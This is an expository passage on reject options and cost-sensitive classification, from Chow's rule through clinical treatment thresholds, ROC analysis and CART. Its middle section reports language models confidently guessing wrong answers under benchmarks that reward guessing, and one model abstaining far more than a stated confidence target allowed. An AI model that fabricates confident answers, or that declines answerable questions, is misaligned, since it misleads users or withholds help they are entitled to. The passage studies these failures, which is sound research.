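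This estimate is accurate only if the posteriors are. An overconfident machine rejects few cases, and the formula then underestimates the error rate. Chow suggested testing the designer's assumptions about the noise by comparing the calculated curve with one from checked documents.

Rejection can also be all or nothing. In Chow's other example, two equally common classes have flat distributions that partly overlap. Three-eighths of all cases fall in the overlap, where one class has a posterior of 2/3 and the other 1/3. The machine can accept every case in the overlap and be wrong on one-eighth of all cases, or reject every case there and make no errors. Rejecting them takes three rejections for each error avoided, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than three times as much as a rejection.

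It is often useful to test a rejected case again. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, noted that every rejected case has a chance greater than k, in the notation above, of being misclassified if forced into a class. The reject rate therefore cannot exceed the error rate without rejection, divided by k. If a clinic keeps repeating an independent test, that error rate falls exponentially, so the share of people it still cannot classify must fall at least as fast.

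### Rejecting when the two errors differ

Chow's 1970 rule looks only at the highest posterior, which is not enough when a false negative and a false positive have different costs. Let p be the posterior of the positive class, and let c_r be the extra cost of a rejection over a correct decision, the same for both classes. Deciding "negative" then costs p c_FN more than a correct decision on average, and deciding "positive" costs (1 − p) c_FP more. Rejection is cheaper than both when

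c_r / c_FN < p < 1 − c_r / c_FP

This band exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which requires

c_r < c_FP c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of either decision at the probability threshold, where the choice between them is hardest. If rejection does not reduce the expected cost there, it cannot do so at any other probability.

For the clinic, with costs of 20 and 1, the limit is 0.95. If a perfectly accurate second test costs 0.5, the clinic should order it for everyone whose probability of illness is between 0.025 and 0.5. This range is far from symmetrical around 0.5. Someone with a 4% chance of illness is 96% likely to be healthy, but sending that person home has an expected cost of 0.8, which is more than the cost of the test. The diagnosis is much less certain for someone with a 55% chance of illness, but treating that person immediately has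 an expected cost of only 0.45, which is less than the cost of the test. A rule that ordered the test only when confidence was low would wrongly send the first person home and test the second.

At the clinic's prior of 10%, the band covers scores from 0.27 to 2.10. Of every 1,000 people, 389 need the second test. False positives fall from 247 to 16, and false negatives from 8 to 4. The average cost per person, including the second tests, falls 28%, from 0.408 to 0.294. That saving is larger than the 11% the clinic gained by switching from maximum likelihood to minimum risk, but it depends on a second test that is cheap and always right.

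### Scoring "I don't know"

Like Chow's machine, a language model can answer a factual question or decline to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame the persistence of such guesses largely on scoring. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. An error then has the same cost as a rejection, so the rejection threshold sets the required posterior at zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

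Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others right. It scores 60 if it declines those 40 questions, but if it guesses, it scores about 64 and gives about 36 wrong answers. Developers who compete on that score have a reason to prefer guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

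p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p > t. It is Chow's rule with W_c = −1, W_r = 0 and W_m = t/(1 − t), which gives a rejection threshold of t. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 (misprinted in the paper as 2) and 9. With a penalty of 1, the model that guesses scores 28 and the one that declines still scores 60.

The penalty ought to reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm differs between users and applications. Kalai and colleagues therefore accept an arbitrary penalty, as long as the question states it. One model can then, in principle, do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. Without a stated penalty, a model that often abstains does best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does best under others.

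They concede that the scheme penalizes all wrong answers equally. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose lose the same number of points, a simplification that the cost matrix was meant to remove. The scheme is still an improvement on scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers at all.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

The proposal works only if models act on the target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later version in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns the target, t. These are the original scores multiplied by 1 − t, plus t, so the optimal decisions are the same. Kalai and colleagues tried this version on four frontier models. All four abstained more as t rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question, which means that the share of their answers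 that were right was below the target.

Moon tested twelve versions of four openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were short trivia items. Half of the prompts stated only the scoring rule, and the others added a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Averaged over the twelve, the models abstained on this share of 500 questions:

| Prompt | No rule stated | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
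|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line made the models abstain far more often, while changing the target had little effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when errors carried a larger penalty. They also decided inconsistently, declining a question at one target but answering it at a stricter one. This happened on up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model.

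The second row could be flat even if the models followed their instructions, because a model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at every target. But those estimates would be too low, since the models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer.

Moon also showed the models their own candidate answers, told them each answer's probability of being correct (say, 70%), and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that followed the rule would give a 70% answer at a target of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the target. The models therefore did badly even when they did not have to judge their own knowledge, although some also gave weight to their own opinion of the answer.

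These models are small, which may affect the results. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 0.46 on this test, but with the added line it abstained on real questions only 3.4 percentage points more often at a target of 0.9 than at 0.5.

Other tests gave similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied only the penalty in the prompt, and according to Moon the models' abstention rates hardly changed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave eleven frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science with penalties of up to 100 points. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Moon's review of the earlier work concludes that stated penalties and thresholds only partly changed how often models abstained. Models can also be too cautious. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when Kumaran and colleagues (2026) told it to answer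 whenever it was at least 10% confident.

Training has not yet made language models follow confidence targets reliably. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out to train a single model for any target, with Kalai's scores as the reward. It describes a similar earlier attempt that left the rate of false answers largely the same at every target. Moon trained one model on targets of 0.5 and 0.9, which then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient target of 0.3. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. Training on four targets instead of two made it answer fewer questions as the target rose, but the same request still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

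A simpler remedy is to move the threshold out of the model, as radar engineers moved it out of the receiver. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was correct. A separate program used labelled questions to convert that judgment into a probability, which it compared with the target. The share of questions answered then fell as it should, from 46% at a target of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 this method clearly outscored the prompt with the added line. At the two higher targets the scores differed little, partly because no method can gain much there over always abstaining.

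### When confidence does not track correctness

Moon's program needed labelled questions similar to those it would later face. When it was calibrated on one trivia collection and used on another that the models found harder, it answered 29% of the questions at a target of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. It also scored lower than always abstaining when it was not calibrated at all. The models' judgments of their own answers were informative, but they were not probabilities.

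Rejection can fail more completely if errors are no more common among low-confidence cases than among the others. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Their system splits a claim into conditions, uses a separate model to check each condition against the evidence, and abstains if the checks are inconclusive. They report that abstention often halves the error rate among the remaining answers.

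The results in their table are less encouraging for moderate abstention. On the scientific claims, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers reduced the error rate from about 60% to about 50%. On the biomedical questions, it did worse than withholding a fifth at random, because it increased the error rate for all six models, for instance from 51.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4o mini.

Abdaljalil and colleagues also assume that abstaining has no cost (c_r = 0). The minimum-risk policy is then to abstain whenever there is any doubt, which for real scientific claims is nearly always. Answering can have a lower risk than abstaining only if c_r is positive.

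### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes, rather than a single class, that contains the true one at a chosen rate, called coverage, such as 90%. The method scores each case in a labelled calibration sample as 1 minus the model's probability for the true class, then finds the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, it scores every class the same way and includes those at or below the threshold. The coverage holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, provided that new cases come from the same population as the calibration sample.

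With two classes, the set can contain one class, both or neither. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, refer a case to a person unless the set contains exactly one class. They compared several versions of the method on 15 datasets using seven kinds of classifier.

Ordinary conformal prediction did badly on the rare class, because a method can reach 90% coverage overall while missing almost every rare case. In data on truck breakdowns, where 1.7% of cases were failures, gradient-boosted classifiers gave 0.8% coverage of the failures. Computing a separate cutoff for each class raised this to 89.8%. Across all the datasets, average coverage of the rare class rose from 30.5% to 92.2%. These results are strong evidence for using separate cutoffs when missing a rare case is the more serious error.

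The evidence on cost is weaker. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a false negative at 10 and of a false positive at 1. With reviews at 0.5 each, they report an average cost of 0.313 for their method and 0.510 for a cost-based threshold without referral. But their summary table gives 0.021 and 0.340. The 0.021 cannot include reviews, since the method refers 71.9% of cases, which would add 0.36 and bring the total to about 0.38, more than the threshold alone. A version that refers 38.3% of cases comes to 0.33, about the same as the threshold.

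They also calculate the break-even cost of a review, above which reviewing is no longer worthwhile, and find that it rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a false negative goes from 5 to 50. By the reasoning behind the asymmetric band, a review costing 4.35 is not worthwhile if a false positive still costs 1, because deciding "positive" without a review costs at most 1. A break-even cost that high means the threshold used for comparison performed badly, probably because the classifiers' probabilities were poor. Singh and colleagues do not include the asymmetric band among their five baselines, so their results leave open whether conformal sets would beat it.

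Coverage is also a poor guide to how a system will behave in use. Suppose two systems each have 90% coverage. One always names a single class and is wrong in 10% of cases. The other returns an empty set in 10% of cases, refers those to a person and is right in the rest. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, makes this point in general terms and recommends fixing the rule first, then counting its referrals and wrong decisions on a fresh labelled sample. A user needs those counts to calculate an expected cost.

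### The cost of handling rejected cases

Somebody has to deal with every rejected case, and that person can be wrong too. If a reviewer errs with probability ε whatever the true class is, the expected cost of a referral becomes

c_r + ε [ p c_FN + (1 − p) c_FP ]

For the clinic, even a 5% error rate in the second test narrows the band from 0.025–0.50 to 0.029–0.23. Above 0.23, treating people immediately has a lower expected loss than risking a mistaken all-clear from the second test. Singh and colleagues found that referral kept its advantage in their data up to a reviewer error rate of 18%, but they warn that heavy caseloads tire reviewers and raise that rate.

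Reviewers also have limited time. If a system receives 1,000 cases a day and refers 38% of them, and each reviewer can handle 50 a day, seven reviewers will fall further behind every day. The cost of a referral then includes the delay it causes for other cases in the queue, so the system can no longer apply a fixed referral cost to each case separately.

A practical way to handle a shortage is to raise c_r until the number of referrals matches the capacity. Suppose the clinic can give its second test, again assumed to be perfect, to only 100 of every 1,000 people instead of 389. Raising c_r from 0.5 to about 0.91 would limit the test to people whose probability of illness is between about 4.6% and 8.7%. The clinic should treat someone with a probability near 50% without a second test, even though that person's diagnosis is more uncertain.

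## Setting thresholds and judging classifiers when costs are uncertain, 1975–2026

The clinic's cutoff is based on the assumption that overlooking an ill person is 20 times as bad as treating a healthy one. A real clinic has to estimate this ratio. Since 1975, medical researchers have calculated cost ratios from death rates, asked patients and doctors for them, and inferred them from the decisions doctors already make. Often they can only narrow the ratio to a range, so statisticians have also developed ways to compare classifiers over many cost ratios at once.

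### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. The patient either has one particular illness or does not, and an effective treatment exists. The benefit B is how much better off ill patients are with the treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse off the treatment leaves patients who don't have the illness. The rule is to treat when the probability of illness exceeds H/(H + B).

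This is the probability threshold of the minimum-risk rule, with H as c_FP and B as c_FN. Pauker and Kassirer's version is useful because doctors can often find H and B in published studies. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, does this for a suspected clot in a deep vein. Such a clot can travel to the lungs and kill, while the drugs that prevent this can cause fatal bleeding. Habbema estimates the short-term risk of death as follows:

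| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Clot | 2% | 10% |
| No clot | 1% | 0% |

Treatment saves 8 in every 100 patients who have a clot and kills 1 in every 100 who do not. The threshold probability of a clot for treatment is therefore 1/(1 + 8), or 11%. If a doctor is sure only that the ratio of benefit to harm lies between 5 and 15, the threshold lies between about 6% and 17%. That range is enough to decide whether to treat most patients. For patients whose probability of a clot falls within it, Habbema suggests giving more weight to considerations other than short-term death.

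The doctor can also order a venogram, an X-ray of the veins. Habbema assumes that it is always right but kills 0.2% of patients. The venogram then works like the clinic's perfect second test, with a cost of 0.2 set against error costs of 8 and 1, and is worth its risk when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%. Pauker and Kassirer covered tests that can be wrong in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The range is narrower for such tests. Below it, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above it, even a negative result would not justify withholding treatment.

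Death rates alone leave out money, which can change the answer completely. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated thresholds for treating fever as malaria in rural Burkina Faso. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five but only 0.14% of older patients, and assumed, deliberately on the high side, that the drugs kill one patient in 10,000. A course of treatment costs €1 for a young child and €2 for anyone older. If averting a death is worth €3,150, the threshold for a young child is

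(1 + 0.0001 × 3,150) / (0.037 × 3,150) = 1.1%

The other thresholds follow in the same way:

| What counts as harm | Under five | Five and over |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| Deaths and drug costs, €3,150 per death averted | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| Deaths and drug costs, €525 per death averted | 5.4% | never treat |

In the rainy season, malaria causes about 25% of fevers in people aged five and over. If only deaths count, these patients should have a rapid test. If money counts too, the test is not worth using, because it costs €0.71 and is worth at most €0.64, and a 25% probability of malaria is too low to justify the standard drugs. An older drug combination costs €0.14 and lowers the treatment threshold to 10.3%, so the patients should get that instead.

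Bisoffi and colleagues recommend treating every young child with a fever, even in the dry season, when only 3.2% of these fevers are malaria. That advice depends on using the higher value for averting a death. At the lower value, €525, the treatment threshold is 5.4%, so these children would go untreated. Both values come from benchmarks for cost-effective health spending, so the range reflects a disagreement about how much to spend to avert a death, which further study of malaria could not resolve. Gouvernet and colleagues report that doctors are reluctant to count costs because they fear that patients will get worse treatment to save money.

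### Asking for costs and inferring them

The standard way to measure harms other than death or lost money is to offer people imaginary gambles. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978) illustrates this with an umbrella. Staying dry under an umbrella in the rain and walking without one on a dry day are the best outcomes, with a value of 1, and getting wet is the worst, with a value of 0. To value carrying an umbrella on a dry day, an interviewer asks what chance of a best outcome, with getting wet as the alternative, would be equally attractive. Someone who answers 90% values it at 0.9. Carrying the umbrella needlessly therefore costs 0.1 and getting wet costs 1, so this person should take an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

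Albert doubted that patients can compare death or pain with days off work in this way, or that their answers about gambles always reflect their preferences. Values also differ between people, so a strict analysis would need new interviews for every patient. Kassirer replied that people's values are often similar enough for the method to improve on informal judgment. Albert found that most analyses that measured values took them from the same expert doctors who had supplied the probabilities. Doctors' values may not match their patients', and Albert thought it wrong to rely on either alone.

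Another approach is to infer the costs from a threshold that a doctor already accepts. Solving the threshold formula for the cost ratio gives

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − t) / t

A doctor who treats whenever the probability of illness is above 5% is acting as if missing the illness were 95/5, or 19, times as bad as treating needlessly. Needless treatment can also be the worse error. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) gives the example of chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, which doctors want to be almost certain is cancer before they start. Requiring 95% certainty would imply that needless chemotherapy is 19 times as bad as withholding it from someone with cancer.

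This calculation is useful when a harm is hard to put a number on. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024) mentions the psychological and social harm of removing both breasts to prevent cancer in a woman with a BRCA1 mutation. A doctor can start from the patient's actual probability instead of asking her to quantify that harm directly. If the probability is 20%, the doctor can ask whether failing to act when action is needed would be at least four times as bad as acting needlessly, which many people can answer even if they could not name a ratio.

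Doctors' decisions respond to harms and benefits. *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014) presented 41 physicians with cases of suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, and acute leukaemia. In the basic embolism case, 98% chose to treat. When the case changed so that treatment required a higher probability of disease, only 39% did. For leukaemia, the share was 66% in the basic case, 20% when the threshold was higher and 88% when it was lower. These large shifts are in the right direction, but they do not show that each doctor switched at the right probability. Inferring a cost ratio from a decision also requires knowing what probability the doctor had in mind. A doctor who overestimates the risk of disease will seem to fear missing it more than they do.

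### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

When the cost ratio is uncertain, it helps to know which cutoffs could be best under any ratio. The ROC curve, which plots a test's detection rate d against its false-positive rate f, gives the answer. The average cost at any point on it is

c_FN P(+) (1 − d) + c_FP P(−) f

Points with equal average costs therefore lie on a straight line with slope

(c_FP × negative prior) / (c_FN × positive prior)

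Lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs. To find the minimum-risk cutoff on a smooth curve, a designer can draw a line with this slope above the curve and lower it until the two touch.

Merck Manuals' *Effect of Changing the Cutoff Point of the WBC Count* provides five real points for such a curve. They come from patients who had operations for suspected appendicitis, a condition that tends to raise the white blood cell count. The last column shows the slopes for which each policy has the lowest average cost:

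| Operate if the count exceeds | False positives | Appendicitis detected | Best for slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nobody) | 0% | 0% | above 3.0 |
| 14,300 | 19% | 57% | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| 13,400 | 22% | 61% | none |
| 12,850 | 25% | 68% | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| 11,500 | 38% | 78% | 0.64 to 0.8 |
| 10,500 | 47% | 84% | 0.30 to 0.64 |
| (everybody) | 100% | 100% | below 0.30 |

Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis. If overlooking it is four times as bad as a needless operation, the slope is 0.70/(4 × 0.30), or 0.58, and the best cutoff is 10,500. If the two errors are equally bad, the slope is 2.3 and the best cutoff is 14,300. A slope of 1 gives the maximum-likelihood cutoff, 12,850. Medical researchers often choose this same cutoff by maximizing the Youden index, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

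No cost ratio makes 13,400 the best cutoff. A hospital could toss a coin for each patient to choose between cutoffs of 14,300 and 12,850. Its false-positive rate would be the same as at 13,400, but it would detect 62.3% of cases instead of 61.3%. On the plot, 13,400 lies below the straight line between its neighbours. In papers from 1997 and 2001, Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett used this idea to compare sets of classifiers. They drew the convex hull, a line stretched over the top of all the classifiers' points, and discarded every point beneath it. A user needs only the remaining points, whatever the costs and priors turn out to be.

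This holds for the true error rates, but a sample only estimates them. The percentages in the appendicitis table are consistent with only 32 patients who did not have the disease. One fewer false positive among them would have put the 13,400 cutoff on the hull, so the table is too weak as evidence for a hospital to rule that cutoff out.

### Cost curves and decision curves

The convex hull shows which classifiers could be best but does not directly show by how much. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte addressed this with cost curves, which they introduced in 2000. Suppose the clinic can replace its score with one of two yes-or-no tests. Test A detects 60% of ill people with 5% false positives, and test B detects 95% with 50% false positives. Drummond and Holte plot a test's cost against

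x = c_FN P(+) / [ c_FN P(+) + c_FP P(−) ]

which is near 0 when false positives matter most and near 1 when false negatives do. Dividing the average cost by the denominator of x gives (1 − d)x + f(1 − x), so each test becomes a straight line. Test A's line rises from 0.05 to 0.40, and test B's falls from 0.50 to 0.05. They cross at x = 0.56. With one person in ten ill, this corresponds to a false negative costing 11.6 times as much as a false positive.

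The clinic can therefore choose test B without deciding whether the right ratio is 15 or 30, as long as it is sure that the ratio exceeds 11.6. At its usual ratio of 20, the average cost per person is 0.55 with test B and 0.845 with test A. Adding lines to the plot for sending everybody home and for treating everybody shows when a test is worse than no test. This happens for test A when the ratio is below 0.75 and for test B when it is above 90.

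Medical researchers more often use decision curves, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. A decision curve plots a model's "net benefit" against the probability threshold t. If the model correctly classifies TP patients as positive, wrongly classifies FP patients as positive, and there are n patients in all, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the cost ratio c_FP/c_FN that the threshold t implies. Net benefit counts the ill patients the model finds and subtracts the needless treatments, multiplied by this factor to put them in the same unit.

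*Routine Biomarkers in Paediatric Appendicitis Stratification* (2026) provides an example. Its model uses blood tests, age and sex to identify complicated appendicitis in children. One of its thresholds is 0.303, chosen to detect at least 90% of complicated cases. The published percentages correspond to about these counts:

| Model's probability | Complicated | Not complicated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.303 | 558 | 259 |
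| Below 0.303 | 62 | 253 |

A threshold of 0.303 implies that missing a complicated case is 2.3 times as bad as treating a simpler one as complicated. The model's net benefit is 558/1,132 − (259/1,132) × 0.435, or 0.393. Treating every child as a complicated case would give 620/1,132 − (512/1,132) × 0.435, or 0.351. The model's advantage is equivalent to finding four more complicated cases per 100 children with no extra false positives.

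A threshold that looks balanced can make a useful model worse than no model. The paper also gives a threshold of 0.448, chosen with the Youden index, at which the model finds 446 complicated cases with 125 false positives. If missing a case is still 2.3 times as bad as a false positive, the model's net benefit at this threshold is 0.346, slightly less than that of treating every child as a complicated case.

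The two thresholds also provide a check on the model's probabilities. Of the 246 children with estimates between 0.303 and 0.448, 112 (46%) had complicated appendicitis, so the model's estimates in this range were too low. Net benefit takes such errors into account because it uses the outcomes of actual decisions.

At any one threshold, net benefit equals P(+) minus the average cost divided by c_FN, so it ranks models in the same order as average cost. Doctors can use a decision curve to check whether one model is best at every threshold they consider reasonable. If the curves cross within that range, the plot alone is not enough to choose between the models. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that researchers who use decision curves have avoided reducing each curve to a single number, the area under it.

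### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Researchers who want a single figure usually use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.775 for test A and 0.725 for test B. If the clinic chose by AUC, it would buy test A, although test B costs a third less to use at the clinic's cost ratio.

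In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that the AUC has a deeper fault than ignoring the costs. Suppose a user sets the best threshold for each cost ratio, and scale the costs so that c_FP = t and c_FN = 1 − t. If t varies in the same way as the classifier's own posteriors, the average cost is

2 P(+) P(−) (1 − AUC)

This works because a share t of the people with posterior t are ill. Weighting the healthy people who score above t by t therefore counts the pairs in which a healthy person outranks an ill one, and 1 − AUC is the proportion of healthy–ill pairs ranked this way. The false-negative term counts the same pairs again, which gives the factor of 2.

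The AUC therefore averages over cost ratios, but the classifier determines how much weight each ratio gets. With test A, 10.5% of the clinic's patients test positive and have a posterior of 0.57, while the rest have 0.045. Test A's AUC gives about 90% of the weight to a cost ratio of 21 and the rest to a ratio of 0.75. Test B's AUC gives 55% of the weight to a ratio of 4.7 and 45% to a ratio of 90. The harm of overlooking an illness cannot depend on which test the clinic buys, so Hand called the measure incoherent. He proposed the H-measure, which uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier.

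Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. If a user instead sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen person, and all values of t are equally likely whatever the classifier, the average error rate is ½ + P(+) P(−)(1 − 2 AUC). This rate depends on the classifier only through its AUC, so AUC is then a coherent measure.

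Both calculations are correct, but they describe different users. Flach and colleagues' user chooses a threshold without considering costs. This is a poor policy for the clinic, which would misclassify 45% of people with test A and 46% with test B, compared with 10% if it sent everybody home. Their interpretation is more natural when capacity determines the threshold, as when a hospital treats its highest-scoring patients until it runs out of beds. Hand's objection still applies to a clinic that knows something about its costs.

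Users of the H-measure must still choose a distribution of costs. Hand's original default was symmetric around equal costs and gave less than 1% of the weight to thresholds below the clinic's 0.048. In 2014 Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos proposed a default that treats errors on the rarer class as more serious. It peaks where costs are inversely proportional to the priors, which the maximum-likelihood rule also assumes.

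In another interpretation, by Flores and colleagues, the AUC of a calibrated model is its accuracy averaged over different class frequencies, where the model's own scores again determine the weights. The AUCs of two models trained on the same data can therefore correspond to different hypothetical populations. (The printed theorem has an extra factor of one half, which would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.)

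### Scoring rules as averages over costs

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if a model halves every probability. Doctors who apply a threshold need the probabilities themselves to be right. Proper scoring rules assess those probabilities, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If a model gives an ill person probability q of being ill, the penalty is (1 − q)² under the Brier score and −ln q under log loss. For a healthy person given the same probability, the penalties are q² and −ln(1 − q).

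These formulas do not mention costs, but Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper scoring rule is an average of cost-weighted errors over all thresholds. To see this for the Brier score, let a false positive cost t and a false negative cost 1 − t, so that the best threshold is t. An ill person with estimate q is a false negative at every threshold above q. Giving each threshold a weight of 2 and adding up the costs gives

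∫ from q to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²

For log loss, the weight is 1/[t(1 − t)] instead of 2, and the same integral gives −ln q.

The Brier score gives equal weight to all thresholds between 0 and 1. Half of that weight goes to thresholds above 0.5, which are irrelevant to a screening clinic because they imply that a needless treatment is worse than an overlooked illness. Log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%, which suits rare and serious diseases better, but it gives heavy weight to thresholds of one in a million, which no doctor would use.

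Either score can therefore mislead a clinic that knows roughly what its costs are. Suppose an ill person's estimated probability falls from 6% to 4%, which is below the clinic's threshold. The clinic no longer treats the person and incurs a cost of 20, yet the Brier score rises by only 0.04 and log loss by 0.41. If the estimate instead falls from 90% to 50%, the clinic still treats the person and loses nothing, but the Brier score rises by 0.24 and log loss by 0.59.

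### Scoring models over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues also average over conditions, but only plausible ones. The user fixes a cost ratio and gives the lowest and highest plausible prevalence of the disease. Their score averages a variant of net benefit over that range. The average is uniform in the log odds of the disease, so if the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

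Suppose the clinic keeps its cost ratio of 20 and expects between 5% and 20% of people to be ill. The likelihood-ratio threshold then ranges from 0.95 down to 0.20. Misstating a likelihood ratio of 10 as 50 would not change any decision in this range, because both values exceed every threshold. The method therefore ignores such errors by truncating the model's probabilities at the two limits. The resulting formula resembles log loss with its extremes cut off and is as easy to compute.

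Flores and colleagues applied this approach to a severity score that predicts deaths in intensive care. When they compared African American and white patients over the same range of death rates, the predictions were consistently less accurate for African American patients, even though the AUC was noticeably higher for them. The score separated African American patients well by risk, but its probabilities for them were badly miscalibrated. Among white patients, miscalibration barely reduced accuracy. The AUC does not measure calibration, so it cannot detect this problem, which recalibrating the score for African American patients could largely fix.

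The comparison is only an illustration. About a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth died, so only around one patient in a hundred was an African American who died. Flores and colleagues say the sample is too small for general conclusions. Their score also requires a fixed cost ratio. They can let costs vary, but the formulas then become hard to interpret and slow to compute. Fixing the ratio is less limiting than it sounds, because costs and priors affect decisions only through their combined ratio. A wider range of disease frequencies therefore covers the same thresholds as a range of costs would, although it may weight them differently.

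Better predictions can also come too late or cost too much. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, add the costs of testing to the costs of errors. In their framework, a doctor should stop testing when the expected cost of deciding now is no higher than the cost of the next test plus the expected cost of deciding after it. They divided the information in each of four existing datasets (on breast cancer, heart disease, diabetes and deaths in intensive care) into three stages. Waiting for all the information gave the lowest total cost in some datasets, but acting earlier did in others, even though a later model could predict better.

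These results illustrate how the method works more than when doctors should act. Foo and Chang pick one stage for each whole dataset, whereas a doctor could stop early for clear cases and keep testing only the patients near the threshold. Some of the stages are also artificial. The three breast cancer stages are the average, the variability and the worst values of the same cell measurements, all taken from a single image. In the intensive care data, age and sex come last, after the laboratory results, although a hospital records them at admission.

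## Cost matrices in machine learning, 1984–2003

Doctors who set treatment thresholds usually know that one error is worse than the other, but a program that learns from labelled examples can account for this only if someone supplies the costs. Machine-learning researchers of the 1980s and 1990s mostly compared such programs by accuracy, the share of new cases classified correctly, and designed them to maximize it. A program that maximizes accuracy approximates the most-probable-class rule, which costs the clinic 2.7 times as much as the minimum-risk rule.

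Researchers could account for unequal costs by changing the training examples, the learning algorithm or the rule for making the final decision. By 2003 they had tried all three, and changing the decision rule had mostly worked best in experiments.

### Altered priors in decision trees

A decision tree classifies a case with a series of questions, such as whether a score exceeds 1. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the class. To grow a tree, a program chooses the question that best separates the classes in the training examples, splits the examples by the answer and repeats this within each group.

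Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone addressed unequal costs in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, known as CART after the program it describes. One of their methods multiplies each class's prior by the cost of misclassifying its members, then rescales the products to sum to 1. For the clinic, the products are 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 for the ill and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for the healthy, so the altered priors are 0.69 and 0.31. The program then grows the tree as if 69% of people were ill. It labels a leaf with 10 ill people and 90 healthy ones "ill", because their cost-weighted counts are 200 and 90.

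Altered priors can also change which questions the tree asks. CART can measure the impurity of a group by the Gini index, which for two classes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of ill people. It chooses the question that leaves the lowest average impurity. Suppose the clinic's tree can ask only one question, the result of one of the two tests from the cost-curve example, test A (60% of ill people detected, 5% false positives) or test B (95% and 50%):

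| Prior of illness | Average p(1 − p) after test A | Average p(1 − p) after test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| 0.69 (altered) | 0.157 | 0.154 |

The program selects test A with the true prior and, by a small margin, test B with the altered prior. Test B is the right choice because it has the lower average cost at the clinic's cost ratio.

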